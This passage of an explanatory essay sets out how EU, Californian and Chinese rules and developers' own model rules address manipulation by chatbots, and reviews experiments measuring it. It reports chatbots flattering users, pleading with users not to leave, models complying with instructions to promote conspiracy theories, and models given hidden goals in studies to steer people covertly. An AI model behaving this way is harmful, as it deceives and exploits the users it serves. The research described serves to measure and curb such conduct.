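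What a company should have known depends on the date. By 2023, researchers had described sycophancy and linked it to training on people's preferences. OpenAI therefore could not have regarded it as an unknown risk in April 2025, and some of its testers had noticed something was wrong. In its favour, it withdrew the update within days and explained publicly what had happened. The makers of companion apps have had the results of the farewell audit since August 2025. A company whose app still gives such replies can hardly say that nobody chose them, because it has since chosen to keep them.

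De Freitas has advised companies to reconsider these tactics, partly because angry customers may leave or sue. That risk gives companies a reason to drop the begging and the descriptions of restraining the user, but much less reason to drop the promise of one more thing, which kept people in the conversation longest and did not make them want to quit the app.

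## Rules that draw the line: laws and developers' own

When the risk of losing customers doesn't stop a company from using a manipulative tactic, a law might, or a rule that developers train their models to follow. Both need a definition of manipulation that a company's lawyers can't easily interpret in the company's favor.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and a practice breaks it only if all of these are true:

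1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
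5. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how EU officials read these conditions. The guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation, according to the Commission's accompanying announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

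Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The European Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert, as exploiting weaknesses or biases, and as often benefiting the manipulator at the other person's expense. A persuader is open about the aim, gives accurate and relevant information, and may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The Commission's description of manipulation is close to the hidden-influence account of Susser and colleagues, but the ban also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. A chatbot that worked on Ana's guilt could therefore be manipulating her even if she saw what it was doing.

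The standard for an informed decision is surprisingly high. People must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. Tom, who read a dozen true facts that a scoring model had picked to change his mind about his street, would not meet it. The campaign would probably still be allowed, because a changed opinion about traffic is hardly a significant harm.

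### The loan and the farewell

Ana's loan was in pounds, so suppose the bank sells the same loan in Ireland, with the same figures in euros. The table applies the conditions to two of the bank's tactics and one reply from the farewell audit. The first condition holds in all three cases.

| Condition | Invented deadline | Offer held back until Ana is tired | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
|---|---|---|---|
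| Technique | Deceptive | Manipulative, if the timing is hidden | Manipulative, and deceptive about the need |
| Objective or effect | The bank wants a hasty sale | The bank wants a sale she might refuse in the morning | An effect, if the plea is what keeps her there |
| Distorted behaviour and impaired decision | Yes, if she would have looked elsewhere | Yes, if rest would have changed her answer | Doubtful for a single goodbye |
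| Significant harm | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very unlikely from one reply |

The late-night offer closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of manipulation, a hidden system that reads consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. But the ban doesn't cover all manipulation. If Ana could have found a loan for €400 less the next morning, she has lost €400 over four years, which is probably not the kind of financial harm the ban covers. The Commission would also consider how vulnerable she was, how long the harm lasted and how many customers it affected. If 50,000 people each lost €400, the bank would have taken €20 million. However, the Commission adds that the effect on individuals must be significant in each case, so the ban may not apply to a bank that takes a small amount from each of many customers.

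Article 5(1)(b), the neighbouring ban, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. Tiredness is not on that list, but poverty may fall under it, so the bank would have been at greater legal risk if it had aimed the late offers at people in debt. This ban also requires significant harm.

Ana would do better under ordinary consumer law, which has no such threshold. EU rules from 2005 forbid traders to hurry customers into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. Nobody has to show that the customer lost much or that a machine was involved. As the Commission notes, European judges have also held that accurate information can mislead when the way a trader presents it distorts the customer's decision.

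The guidelines give two easily confused examples of companion apps. The ban may cover an app that imitates human emotion and makes users dependent on it, with possible results such as suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app whose human-like design makes it more appealing and increases its use, if the app does nothing else manipulative and is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment. The apps differ mainly in what happens to their users, which a regulator could not see by reading transcripts.

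A single plea that keeps Marta up another minute is much closer to the harmless app. The European Commission says that brief and reversible effects may count for more when they happen often, and that a regulator can act before addiction develops if it is reasonably likely. A case against a nightly plea is therefore possible in principle, but it would need evidence about what such pleas do over months, which nobody has yet collected. The case would be easier to make if the users were children, since the guidelines treat an app that fosters unhealthy attachment in children as potentially harmful to their development.

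Because of the harm requirement, the Act also permits some influence that its own guidelines would call manipulative. One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It is outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasting. Renzo would still object that the chatbot has not left users free to decide how to pursue their health. Another app in the guidelines uses subliminal methods to teach languages, but it is not considered manipulative because it tells its users about the methods and they agree. Telling users and getting their agreement seems the better way to excuse a hidden technique.

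### Effect without intent

The law covers effects as well as objectives, so it can apply even if a company doesn't want its chatbot to distort anyone's behaviour. This avoids one of the hardest questions about companion apps. The European Commission goes further and says that a system can use manipulative techniques without any human intending it, because its training text was full of them or because human raters gave manipulative replies better scores. This is close to the looser sense of "manipulate" that Pepp and Nyholm have considered.

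The word "purposefully" in the Act leaves this reading open to challenge. A company could argue that a technique nobody chose has no purpose. The Commission answers that the technique need only "objectively aim" at influence that undermines autonomy. But in paragraph 57 of the same guidelines, it says officials should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. A judge who followed that advice might read "purposefully" more narrowly than the Commission does.

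Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, makers of general chatbots must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way. They must also take proportionate steps to prevent such behaviour, including safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user controls and clear information. If manipulative behaviour is incidental and the maker has taken these steps, the system does not count as using manipulative techniques. In practice, compliance therefore often depends on whether the company was careless. This is close to Baron's view that a manipulator can be reckless about the means, and it gives companies a reason to check what their chatbots say to people who are leaving.

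National authorities enforce the ban. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken it can complain to one of them, and when a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the system is illegal. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority has to prove every condition of the ban and the links between them, while other laws often require less proof. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for breaches of privacy law, including a lack of proper age checks, without having to decide whether Replika had manipulated anyone.

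### Telling people what they are talking to

Article 50 of the AI Act requires much less. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The article also covers deepfakes and some published text. The chatbot duty is far easier to enforce because no one has to prove harm or manipulation. The maximum fine is lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

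The duty fits the undisclosed accounts on Change My View very well. It does almost nothing for Marta or Ana, who both knew they were talking to a program but not what its purpose was. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a political chatbot's purpose halved its influence, while a plain AI label had no effect. The European Commission accepts that a chatbot can carry a label and still distort someone's decision badly enough to break the ban.

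A stronger form of disclosure might flag manipulation during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw a warning after the third reply. From then on, the screen marked each manipulative reply, and a click revealed the tactic, the phrase that used it and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of participants who had no warnings.

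Such warnings may be hard to provide outside a laboratory, because they relied on the AI to label its own manipulation. At every turn it recorded which tactic it was going to use, and the interface displayed that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A law could require companies to disclose the instructions they have given a chatbot, but it could not easily require them to list tactics that the model picked up in training and the company never wrote down.

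Smith and colleagues also tested the warnings only on an AI that was manipulating people. Someone who learns that an adviser has a harmful hidden aim will distrust everything it says, including the good advice. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the software falsely flagged an honest chatbot, which classifiers as poor as this one would often do.

### Laws written for companion apps

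Lawmakers have started to write rules for companion chatbots, largely because of lawsuits by bereaved parents. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family. The companies in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. These suits rely on long-standing legal ideas such as negligence and defective products, and do not require a definition of manipulation.

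California's law, in force since January 2026, follows from such cases. A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill also targeted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. The final law covers the gravest harms and the risk that users will mistake a chatbot for a human, but it doesn't protect adults from companion chatbots that beg them to stay.

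China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 almost directly addressed how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. It told providers not to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and not to obstruct users who wanted to leave an emotional companion service. It also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The clause against obstruction is much easier to apply than the European ban, because an inspector only has to say goodbye to the chatbot and read its reply. But the same draft covered what chatbots may say about politics and national security, and a government that decides which emotional influence is unhealthy may also want to control other kinds of influence.

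The three approaches focus on different features of a conversation. California's law is mostly about who is speaking, as in the hidden-influence account. The Chinese draft covers pressure and the provider's aims. The EU's rule requires both an impaired ability to decide and harm. Few philosophers would include harm in a definition of manipulation, but a legislature may reasonably leave small wrongs unregulated, as it does most lies.

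### A right against manipulation

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein goes further than a list of duties for companies, arguing that people have a right not to be manipulated. He thinks Kantians and people who care mainly about welfare can both accept this as a moral right, for different reasons.

He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban on manipulation would be vague and would cover much of flirting, advertising and family life. So he would begin with specific practices that resemble theft because they take people's money or time without their real agreement, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are much easier to start than to cancel. Ana's invented deadline would be an obvious candidate.

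A list of banned practices gives companies fair warning, which the phrase "significant harm" does not. But when training rewards whatever keeps people talking, a model may find a tactic that no legislator has heard of, and may use it on one user and not the next. Lawmakers who banned pleading in 2024 would not have thought to ban the promise of "one more thing". A list therefore needs something like the general right behind it, to help judges decide whether a new tactic belongs with the old ones.

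### What developers tell their models

Some developers have written rules of their own. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its chatbot Claude should behave and is used in training. The constitution allows Claude to influence people with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. It also suggests that Claude check whether it would be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them.

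The constitution's approach draws on several philosophical accounts. The ban on exploiting weakness is Rudinow's, the rule about emotion is close to Noggle's early view, and the check is a version of the hypothetical disclosure test. This approach deals with Ana's bank quite well. Under the constitution, businesses that build on Claude may limit what it does but may not turn it against their own customers, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. For companions, the aim is that people return to Claude only as they would to a friend who is good for them, and not out of compulsion.

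OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The December 2025 version tells the model not to steer users in pursuit of an "agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising some views and leaving out others. This rule is closer to the accounts based on reasons. It would prohibit the selective presentation of facts to Tom, which a rule against exploiting weakness might miss. However, "of its own" doesn't obviously cover Ana's case, because her bank supplied the agenda. Other passages tell the model not to flatter users and to respect their real-world relationships.

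Both documents are stricter than the law. Neither sets a threshold of harm, so a chatbot that begged a user not to leave when they said goodbye would violate both, even if it harmed nobody. But users cannot enforce them, and the companies can rewrite them at any time.

The evidence that models follow their developers' rules is mixed. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery in February 2025, but two months later it released an update that it had to withdraw for flattering people. When Costello's team told models to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused, but Claude Opus 4.6 usually complied and made people believe them more. Claude's behaviour is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution, because the instruction came from the researchers and the people it misled had not asked for it. Anthropic could point out that a model told to argue one side may treat the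 task as an exercise, but a user could still come away believing a falsehood.

### Turning a definition into a test

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation on real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They think every attempt does some harm, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. If the attempt also changes what someone believes or does in a way that is bad for them, that is a second harm. Their threshold is lower than the AI Act's "significant harm", partly because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical.

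The team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered three subjects, and in each, people could act on what they had decided.

| Subject | What people decided | What they could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | How far they supported a policy | Sign a petition or donate part of their bonus |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see an adviser or invest an extra bonus |
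| Health | Which of two food supplements they preferred | Ask to consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial |

The researchers made up the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so at the end. About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and in every chat the researchers gave it a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the risky fund. For half of these people, they also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the rest, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

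Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt or fear, hostile talk about other groups, making people doubt their surroundings or their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The most common were hostile talk and appeals to fear and guilt.

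The group that met over three times as many of these tactics did not change more in every area, though it should have changed a good deal more if such tactics were what changed people's minds. In public policy, the two chatting groups did not differ significantly, though both moved more than the people who had read cards. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but not at reversing a view or getting them to invest. In health, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences.

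Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics. People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged. Hostile talk about others and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more belief change. These links are exploratory, since the team tested many combinations without correcting for chance, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. The guilt result does fit the farewell experiment, in which guilt did not explain why people stayed.

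The results in India also differed from those in Britain and America on nearly every comparison. In the policy and health studies, people in India were more willing to sign, donate or pay, although their beliefs had strengthened less. An Indian regulator could therefore learn little from a test done in Britain. A test that measured only beliefs would also have missed much of the effect in India.

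The study doesn't show that manipulation fails. Both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal, so on Susser and colleagues' account both groups may have been manipulated, one more crudely than the other. The eight tactics do not include flattery or the selection of true facts. They would cover Ana's invented deadline and the chatbot's disappointment, but not the hidden commission or the late hour. The model's lead over the cards may be due to good explanation as much as to anything underhand, because a conversation can answer questions and hold people's attention. The researchers acknowledge this by calling what they measured "persuasive efficacy".

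DeepMind is testing a product of its own company, Google, although it has published the method so that others can check it. The studies cover single text conversations and leave out companionship and romance, which account for much of the worry about manipulation.

### Detectors and changed minds

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested the same link in conversations more like Marta's. The researchers asked 1,035 people in America and Britain to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In most conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot, or meant to do the person good. People rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

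Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points, up or down. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden aim was harmful. The researchers also ran the conversations through tools that earlier teams had designed to detect manipulation, lying or unethical persuasion. Only one of the tools' scores, a general rating of how persuasive the AI had been, was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

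This is a problem for enforcing a law by scanning transcripts, but it isn't quite a failure of the tools. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a text can be manipulative without changing anyone's mind. They also measured how far a belief moved but not in which direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's advice counted the same as one who was persuaded by it. Some of the beliefs were not clearly harmful either, such as the belief that AI can provide emotional support, which is at least partly true.

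The team next asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation. The predictions correlated with the real changes (between 0.38 and 0.46) but missed by 14 to 17 points on average. Guessing no change for everyone would have missed by about 16. So the models could often identify who would change more than others, but they were of little use for predicting how much any one person would change.

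Tests without human participants give much neater results. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models through 1,000 invented situations, from consumer advice to emotional support, and scored them on 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than the other nine. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was one of the most capable models but among the lower scorers, which suggests that a developer can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative. Simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more (a correlation of −0.89).

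No study of real people has found anything like that. GPT-4o played the user in these conversations and was also the judge, so the neat relationship may show mainly that GPT-4o is consistent in how it portrays and judges manipulated people. Such tests are cheap and useful for comparing what models write, so a company could run one before every release, but they are not evidence of how that writing affects people.

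The European ban requires that evidence, because it applies only when a technique distorts a decision and the distorted decision leads to harm. The farewell experiment came closer to providing it than any of these tests, because it compared each tactic with an ordinary goodbye. A company could make the same comparison for any tactic it suspects in its own app, and could run it for months instead of the researchers' 15 minutes. Many companies already run experiments like this to find out which version of a product people use more, and they would only have to add a question asking the people who stayed whether they were glad they did.
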